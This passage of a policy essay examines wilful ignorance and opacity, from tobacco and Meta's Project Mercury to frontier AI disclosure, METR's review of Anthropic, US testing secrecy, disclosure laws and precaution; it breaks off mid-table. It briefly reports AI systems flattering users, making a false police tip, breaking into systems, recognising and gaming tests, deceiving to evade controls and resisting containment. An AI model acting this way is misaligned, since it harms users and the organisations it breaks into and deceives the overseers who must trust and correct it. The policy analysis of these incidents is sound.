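A head teacher who doubts some teachers but never visits their lessons is in a transformable situation. In the case Alvesson and colleagues cite, a new head simply went to look. A junior trader who sold complicated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis was in an ambiguous situation, because judging the securities took advanced training. A senior partner at the same bank had the experience to judge them but may have had more reason not to, which makes the situation defensive. In a reified situation, the difficulty of finding out and the reluctance to do so reinforce each other, and changing it takes something like the threat of penalties.

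Alvesson and colleagues say that people prefer not to know because of pressures in their industry or profession, the norms of their workplace and personal motives. People learn that asking awkward questions hurts careers, or tell themselves that the matter is somebody else's job. They may also want to keep a good opinion of themselves, which is easier if they never confirm that something is wrong. Poor access to information is another reason to stop asking.

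Alvesson and colleagues' main example is Google. Tristan Harris, who worked on its email service, felt addicted to email and noticed that nobody there was trying to make the product less addictive. He sent a presentation on the company's moral responsibility to 15 to 20 colleagues. By the next day about 400 people were viewing it at once, and the chief executive, Larry Page, had heard about it in three meetings, but nothing happened afterwards. Alvesson and colleagues think that staff took senior managers' silence as a sign that the subject was unwelcome. They admit that this is somewhat speculative, as their account rests on what Harris said in a 2020 documentary. Alternatively, people may have accepted the warning but given it a low priority, which would be a failure to act on a concern rather than a refusal to investigate it.

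In an interview with New Humanist, the sociologist Linsey McGoey defined "strategic ignorance" as the ability to exploit what is unknown to gain or keep power. The term is broader than wilful ignorance because it includes keeping other people ignorant and benefiting from gaps in knowledge that nobody created. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed over who could claim to know least about a drug's safety and effectiveness, because ignorance helps people deny liability after a crisis.

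Motives are hard to prove. Britain's Serious Fraud Office ended an investigation into alleged bribery at the arms company BAE Systems in 2006. McGoey says that Tony Blair, then prime minister, pressed for this to avoid embarrassment, but the government's stated reason was national security. McGoey also concedes that nobody knows how often strategic ignorance works, because the most successful cases never come to light. That is probably true, but then a lack of evidence can never count against the theory. Anyone who accuses a particular company of choosing not to find out therefore needs documents or witnesses.

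### Tobacco research and Meta's Project Mercury

Lawsuits have produced such documents about the tobacco industry. In a 1968 memo, Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, referred to a "gentleman's agreement" among cigarette companies that limited biological research in their own laboratories. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that such an agreement had existed, and that lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid. The companies had known since the 1950s of studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and they could easily have afforded the experiments.

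Yet in 1971 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, where it could do experiments that it was reluctant to do in the United States. An agreement not to investigate can therefore conceal research done more privately elsewhere. Alvesson and colleagues exclude the tobacco industry from their account because they regard its conduct as deliberate deception.

The evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is more recent and more disputed. In November 2025 lawyers for American school districts filed a court document about Project Mercury, a study that Meta began with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), the filing quotes internal documents saying that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. It alleges that Meta then called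 off further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage. One employee allegedly feared the company would look like the tobacco firms, which had known cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

Meta agrees that it stopped the study but says the method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, its spokesman called the work a pilot in which people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving it. The objection is scientifically reasonable because people always know whether they have given up Facebook and their expectations can affect how they feel, but a flaw in a pilot is normally a reason to run a better study.

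Meta did work with outside academics on a larger experiment before the 2020 American election, which paid thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks. In 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that leaving had slightly improved people's mood. This weakens the claim that Meta refused to learn the answer at all, although a study of adults before an election is limited evidence about teenagers.

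Meta is accused of hiding a fact by keeping quiet about a pilot result it trusted. It is separately accused of wilful ignorance, for stopping the research because it feared what more data would show. Both sides accept that the study took place and ended early, but Meta's alleged reason for ending it has not been proven.

Later court cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Both companies said they would appeal (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). That verdict concerned the design of the products, and IBTimes UK wrote in July that no trial had yet tested the claims about the buried research. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, but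 it denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The agreement ended the states' trial less than ten days after it began, before the jury could decide. It also requires Meta to bring in an independent auditor with wide access to information (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026), so Meta will have less control over what others find out.

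### The evidence from frontier AI

AI developers often meet the first two conditions easily, because their staff discuss many possible harms and the companies can afford most tests. It is harder to show why a company did not run a particular test.

OpenAI came close to meeting the definition in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that it praised bad ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release check specifically for flattery, and it went ahead because its other results looked good. Someone therefore suspected a problem, and OpenAI could have afforded a test, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone avoided testing for fear of the result. This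 looks more like poor judgement and a gap in routine testing.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits the definition less well, because the public record does not show that anyone at Anthropic suspected something like it and chose not to check. The company also searched its transcripts for more break-ins and published the results, which is some evidence that it does not prefer ignorance. However, it started that search only after finding the first break-ins, and a company that searches thoroughly in one area may still avoid looking in others.

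These two cases support criticism of the companies' testing, but they neither support a charge of wilful ignorance nor clear the industry of it. Outsiders learnt of Meta's internal research from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021, and from files that lawsuits forced the company to hand over. The allegations about Project Mercury became public five years after the study. If a frontier developer had cancelled a test in 2025 because it feared the result, the proof might well still be confined to its internal messages.

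### Four reasons for skipping a test

Suppose a developer has received complaints from parents and is considering a study of whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more depressed. The developer may have several reasons not to run the study, and the definition treats them differently.

**Lawyers warn that the results could reach a court.** The warning would be realistic. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury in the Los Angeles trial relied heavily on internal documents, most of them Meta's. One was a 2019 presentation stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Even if the law gives a developer an incentive to avoid creating such evidence, a developer that drops its study for that reason is wilfully ignorant, because it has the complaints, can afford the study and fears the answer. Without the complaints, the case for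 calling it wilfully ignorant is weaker. Some lawyers advise against putting anything sensitive in writing, and a company that follows this general advice may have no particular suspicion about its chatbot.

**The study costs too much.** Whether this is a good excuse depends on what the study could prevent. Suppose the chatbot has a 5% chance of doing $200 million of harm, which the developer could prevent with a $10 million redesign if it knew of the problem. The study is then worth 5% × ($200 million − $10 million) = $9.5 million. The developer should run the study if it costs $1 million, but could reasonably refuse if it costs $15 million.

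But the developer may not bear the harm. If it expects to pay only $8 million of the $200 million, a $10 million redesign would lose it money, so it would not act on a bad result and the study has no financial value to it. Its managers can then sincerely say that the study is too expensive, although it is worth more than nine times its price to society. Judging whether a cost is "acceptable" therefore has to include the harm to other people, or any company could excuse itself by ignoring them. The developer's other spending is also evidence. If it readily pays $1 million for studies it expects to be flattering, the price was probably not its real reason for refusing this one.

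**Nobody thought of it.** Without the complaints, the developer might never have considered the question, and then it would not be wilfully ignorant. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser similarly asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology and economics has chosen to be ignorant of physics if she never considered taking it. Under the three conditions, she has not. The developer may still be careless, or it may have divided its work so that nobody was responsible for the question. Alvesson and colleagues would also ask whether staff kept quiet because they had learnt that such questions were unwelcome. If an old message shows that someone raised the matter and a manager told them to drop it, the claim that nobody thought of it is false.

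**The test would create dangerous information.** The developer might want to know whether its model can design a more contagious virus. The most convincing test would be to have the model produce a design and then build it in a laboratory. If the model succeeded, the developer would have instructions for starting a pandemic, and possibly the virus itself. A developer that suspects its model has this ability and declines the test because of this danger can meet all three conditions, yet most people would say it had acted well.

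Wilful ignorance is not always wrong. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel use a more neutral term, "deliberate ignorance", for any conscious choice by a person or group not to seek or use information. The choice need not involve a suspicion or a bad motive. The term covers, for example, someone who may have inherited Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, and decides against a genetic test.

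Kornhauser discusses other cases in which not knowing helps people make better decisions. In a double-blind drug trial, neither doctors nor patients know who received the drug, so their hopes cannot distort the results. Some orchestras have musicians audition out of sight to reduce bias. In both cases, everyone involved knows that the information is missing and why. Doctors and patients in the trial are also ignorant only temporarily, because researchers eventually reveal who took what.

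A decision about whether to be tested for Huntington's disease mainly concerns the person who makes it, but a developer that declines to test for dangerous abilities is risking other people's lives, so it needs a better justification. The information itself must be dangerous, not just embarrassing to have. The developer should also keep the gap in its knowledge as small as it can by testing something safer that would reveal much the same ability. Anthropic's exercise with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, is an example of how this might work. Testing a safer substitute gives a less certain answer, but it is much better than not testing at all.

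A developer could use "too dangerous to test" as an excuse, because outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing the dangerous material. They can, however, look at what the developer does next. If it takes its own suspicion seriously, it will restrict the model as though the test had shown the dangerous ability. A developer that sells the model without safeguards because nobody has demonstrated the danger is using its ignorance as an excuse, like the participants who took the $6 without clicking.

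## What developers and regulators keep from others

A developer whose test gives a worrying result must decide whom to tell. If it tells nobody, the public and the regulator know no more than if the test had never happened. This is opacity, in which one party holds knowledge that others need and cannot get. It differs from organised ignorance, where nobody has put the facts together, because here somebody could answer the question.

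Calling a company "opaque" means little without saying about what and to whom. A test result may be closed to newspaper readers but open to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A hidden fact also counts as opacity only if the people who lack it need it. Regulators cannot see a company's canteen budget, for example, but no decision about AI depends on it. Opacity can also be justified, since a developer that published a working recipe for a virus would reduce opacity but do great harm.

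Computer scientists also use the word for a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read from its weights. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished this difficulty from deliberate secrecy and from most people's inability to read computer code. Secrecy can still prolong the technical problem. Anthropic could study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests because it had access to the model's internal activity, but researchers without the weights cannot repeat the experiment.

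Outsiders are better off if they know that something is missing, because they can ask about a blacked-out paragraph but not about a study whose existence is secret.

### What companies disclose about their public models

Since 2023, a group of researchers has scored the makers of large AI models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies and their flagship models on a 100-point scale covering subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact (Stanford University, 2025).

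The companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. They fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models and what effects this has.

The drop in the average probably overstates the change in the companies' behaviour. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria. The researchers also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding these three companies cannot explain the whole drop, because even if they had all scored zero, the other ten would have averaged 52 (13 × 40 ÷ 10), still below the previous average. Meta, which had been scored before, fell from 60 to 31, though the new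 criteria may account for some of that.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell only to other businesses were much more open than the other nine, earning about five times as many points on average on questions about how they built their models. This may be because corporate customers have lawyers who ask where the training data came from. However, with only four companies in the group, one very open firm can raise the average considerably.

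Companies earn points on the index for disclosing facts, whether or not those facts are reassuring, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. The index also covers only models that companies sell, and some of the most capable models are not for sale.

### Models that only their makers use

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The article relied on insiders, and readers cannot tell whether they are unusually worried or unusually well informed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* provides firmer evidence that such models exist. It lists three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and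 Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026.

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. Staff may let it work on the company's code and computers, it may get out of a test environment, or someone may steal it. Customers, journalists and academics find many of the faults in public models, sometimes within days of a release. They cannot examine a model that only the developer's staff can use, so they depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to show.

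### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before regulators and safety researchers are ready for them.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic showed it. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, records of which staff had contributed to progress, and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it depended on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

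METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They attributed most of the extra speed to AI.

Some of the evidence is public. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Brinsa adds that other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore cannot show whether research has sped up slightly or become almost three times as fast.

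To narrow the range, METR used other evidence, most of which readers cannot see. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove anything that was not already public. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A table shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

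Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But full publication would not have ended the argument, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also compared the public and private versions of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

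The public sentence was accurate on that measure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have pictured a factor of 1.3, and would have had no reason to think the company was close to its own warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

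| | What they could know in November 2026 | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All the records, and the models themselves | A settled view of how much of the speed-up came from AI |
| METR | Most of the data it had requested, and both versions of the August report | A few sensitive items, and its own tests of the unreleased models |
| Governments | The published reports, and anything they had asked for or demanded | Possibly the redacted evidence, since nothing public shows that any government has it |
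| The public | METR's conclusions, the benchmark analysis and a list of what was missing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Some of what the public does not know is therefore being withheld, and some is uncertain even to Anthropic. Governments have more power to find out than METR did, but may know less. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive know about the subject.

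### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Officials finished the framework by early August and told a handful of companies that the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that other firms would not join because they knew too little about the framework.

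Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even say whether the company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore relies on voluntary disclosure. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Conner (2026) reported in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has a copy, or whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. Outsiders also cannot judge how voluntary the framework is. Just Security points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump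 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

Officials were just as secretive when they used compulsion. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. The order came in an unpublished letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned after 19 days on terms negotiated privately with the government. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this leaves the next developer without clear guidance.

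The administration also restricted an existing source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models and used to publish assessments of them. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told it in June to stop publishing while they put the executive order into effect. CAISI's view of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was nevertheless public by July. It judged the model comparable to an American one released about six months earlier.

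The nonprofit group Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, a White House spokesperson replied that the government need not broadcast material to everyone just because it is unclassified. In September officials released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) qualified the headline of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

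Keeping the criteria secret weakens the government's reviews, because when a model is cleared, outsiders cannot tell a careful decision from a favour to a well-connected company. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, makes this point and adds that the same doubt arises when the government blocks a model. Honest officials would therefore also benefit from publishing their criteria.

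### What British and European authorities publish

Britain's AISI tells the public more about particular models. For example, it published its reconstruction of the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked real organisations. But AISI tests models with their developers' permission, not as a regulator. It also does not publish everything it finds, so readers cannot tell whether the published cases are typical.

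The European Commission's AI Office publishes the code of practice that sets out what developers should assess and report. Developers send their full reports to the office, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets in them. The public can therefore read the questions a company had to answer but may not see its answers. Under the American framework, the public can see neither the questions nor the answers.

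### The case for secrecy

Some facts are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's network could help criminals do the same. Test questions also lose their value when they become public, because developers may train models on them, even by accident, and a high score would then reflect memorization more than ability. Companies also say they would have less reason to pay for discoveries if they had to give them away.

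Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a further reason for redacting METR's report in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

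The argument is convincing as applied to a training method but weaker as applied to a single number. If Anthropic had publicly disclosed in August that one indicator stood at 1.97, rivals would not have learned how to reach that value. They might have learned that using AI for research is worthwhile, but OpenAI was already aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

McCandlish's argument may be true, but it also suits a company that competes with those rivals and was about to sell shares to the public. Fast progress might attract investors as easily as it alarms regulators, so it is unclear whether disclosing it would have helped or hurt Anthropic financially. The company gave both a safety reason and a commercial one, and readers do not know which explains a particular redaction. It would help if Anthropic marked the reason beside each deletion.

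### Ways to share without publishing

Confidential audits let an outsider check secret evidence, and METR's earlier work shows that they can also leave the public better informed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the study. METR stated that, except where the text noted it, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators saw drafts with and without redactions, so they could judge whether the deletions would mislead anyone.

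An auditor can also find faults in a company's reasoning. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing problems that included the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's complaint was about what Anthropic had inferred from its data, so more data would not necessarily have helped.

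Auditors can also depend on the companies they study. METR takes no payment from these companies, but it accepts access and free use of their models, and it needs their permission for its next investigation. An evaluator in that position might soften a criticism without noticing. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that any such softening has been limited, but they do not rule it out.

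Every additional person who knows a secret can leak it. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Such precautions are necessary. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

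A government could instead give several independent teams access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar of large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national authority, which checks that they are independent and can protect the data, and the company must then provide data for studies of certain risks to society. A similar rule for chatbot conversations would help university researchers study subjects they now neglect for lack of logs, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several teams could also disagree in public about the same evidence, which a single auditor cannot do. Sharing the conversations would put users' privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their friends.

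When even vetted outsiders cannot see the details, an authority can publish a summary or the rule it applies. De Mooy gives the example of export controls on encryption. For decades the US government has published the key lengths at which the controls apply while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise say which hacking abilities trigger a review of an AI model without publishing the tests. Developers might respond by keeping a model's scores just below the published threshold. But they already have to guess where the threshold is, and an authority can change its tests without changing the rule.

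### What disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

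| | The public gets | Authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | Notice of safety incidents within 72 hours |
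| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full safety framework and model report; notice of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

These laws would have required Anthropic to disclose little of what it redacted. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Doubling the pace of research does not itself meet that definition, though it might make such an incident more likely. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "not yet by a factor of 2" was true, since the figure was 1.97.

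SB 53 covers models that a company only uses internally, which is unusual. However, the summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. They may also be too infrequent for a company whose progress is accelerating. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, measured by its earlier pace, a summary every three months covers six months of progress at that pace. In the EU, most of the duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model that never leaves an American laboratory may fall outside them.

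The incident rules also cover only certain harms. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to evade the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk is materially greater. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not be a reportable incident.

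All these laws let companies protect secrets. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the developer made the redactions honestly.

### People who speak up and agencies that demand answers

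A duty to disclose works poorly if only the company knows when it has broken that duty. Employees may know too, and SB 53 protects some of them. If employees assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

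This protection does not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, or anyone who reports a worrying trend that is neither illegal nor yet a specific danger, such as research moving faster than the public has been led to believe. They have to rely on more general employment law. New York's Act has no whistleblower section of its own. The EU's protection covers more people, including contractors and former staff, but it too depends on a breach of the law. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a federal rule against silencing whistleblowers at the most powerful laboratories. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes this proposal together with a plan for accredited private inspectors inside the companies.

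A government agency that already suspects a problem can demand documents from developers. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

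The FTC did not need a new AI law for this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It can also compel answers, which METR could not. But its powers concern how companies treat consumers, so a fast internal model with no customers is not an obvious subject. The agency normally keeps the documents it collects in an investigation confidential. Unless it brings a case or publishes its findings, the public will know only that the documents exist.

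## Making policy when the possible harms are not all known

Even if developers published every test result, governments would still have to decide what to do about harms that nobody has tested for, and how soon to do it. Measures based on thin evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

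In the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a different risk of acting early, which is that governments may entrench measures that do not work. This is more serious than adopting an unnecessary measure, which officials can drop when they notice the mistake, because an entrenched measure tends to stay. They also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Evidence about risks may therefore arrive more slowly while the models improve faster.

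Still, some evidence has emerged. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the computer scientist who chairs the report says that a number of concerns were only theoretical until the past year. The article gives early signs of deception and cheating as examples.

### The argument for waiting

People who want governments to wait can set out their case like this:

1. Measures that rest on thin evidence often fail or do harm.
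2. Better evidence will arrive if the government waits.
3. The government will still be able to act in time.
4. Premature rules are hard to remove.
5. Therefore the government should wait.

Thin evidence is a problem for a measure aimed at one harm, because officials may pick the wrong harm. It matters less for measures that help against many harms, such as a duty to report accidents or backup systems that let a hospital treat patients when its network is down.

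Policymakers who wait for better evidence need someone to collect it, and the companies that hold the conversation logs and the unreleased models have limited reasons to do so. Some members of Congress want the US government to collect more. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. Under such a bill, the government would gather evidence while it waits.

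It is doubtful that governments can act in time, because laws take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. Some harms also leave no time for a response. If a thief copies a model's weights, a later law will not recover them.

Premature rules can outlive their purpose, although legislators can give them an expiry date. Waiting to regulate can also entrench a mistake, because businesses will resist a product's removal once they depend on it, as Collingridge pointed out.

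### The argument for precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It tells them not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a modest rule, since it only rules out one excuse for delay. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology:

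1. Advanced AI could do serious or irreversible harm.
2. Conclusive evidence may come only with the harm itself.
3. A restriction would prevent the harm.
4. The restriction would cost less than the harm.
5. Therefore developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

Almost anything could do serious harm in some imaginable way, so a claim that a technology could do so needs evidence. There is some evidence that AI could. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking skill.

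That incident also counts against the idea that conclusive evidence arrives only when the harm does. A minor accident can show that a major one is possible, and governments can respond. But nobody can be sure that a smaller accident will come before every kind of disaster.

It is hard to say whether a restriction would prevent a harm that nobody can name, and other developers may carry on regardless. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The argument assumes that those states would not pause too, which a treaty with inspections might change. It also suits Anthropic, which wants to keep building.

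The benefits lost to a restriction may be as uncertain as the harm, because nobody knows what a delayed model would have achieved. But the loss depends heavily on the measure. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies treated the missing evidence of safety as a reason to add safeguards, and still released the models to their customers.

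Since nobody can prove a model harmless in every use, the conclusion is workable only for specific harms, and somebody has to list them.

### Acting and not acting both rest on non-knowledge

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, since both a new technology and a ban on it may do unforeseen harm. Beck made a related point in his 2006 lecture. A government does not know whether an unproven danger exists, so doing nothing relies on an unproven assumption just as acting does.

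Beck drew on the French scholar François Ewald, who thought that precaution requires people to use doubt actively. In Ewald's view, before acting they must ask what they do not know and what they dread or suspect, as well as what they know. They must imagine the worst, much as the philosopher René Descartes imagined a demon who deceived him about everything. This is useful for listing hazards, but there is no natural point at which to stop imagining them, and people who fear inaction can also imagine the worst that might happen if no one acts.

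Beck used the 2003 Iraq war as an example of where this can lead. In his account, governments fought it at least partly to keep chemical and nuclear weapons from reaching terrorists, though they could not know whether this would happen. American investigators later found no stockpiles of such weapons. Beck feared a "diabolical power game with the hysteria of not-knowing", in which leaders promise security they cannot provide.

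The example is a stronger argument against irreversible precautions than against reversible ones. United Nations inspectors were still searching Iraq shortly before the invasion, so governments could have reduced their ignorance by letting them finish. Longer inspections would also have been a precaution, and a reversible one, unlike the invasion, which ended the search.

AI policy in the United States does not fit well with Beck's view that politicians tend to overreact because voters punish them more for failing to prevent a disaster than for responding excessively. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that after Amodei and other company heads called for slower development in September 2026, President Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". A president who regards an industry as vital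 to the stock market may fear slowing it more than failing to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe.

### A regret table

Decision theorists have tried to find rules for choosing when nobody can supply probabilities. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means the loss from an option minus the smallest loss that any available option would have produced in the same circumstances.

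Suppose a government can let developers proceed with a new kind of model, make them pause, or order a staged release, in which a few users get the model first and others follow if nothing goes wrong. The government has thought of one hazard, which may not be real. The losses below are invented and could be in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| | Hazard is real | Hazard is not real | Largest regret |
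|---|---|---|---|
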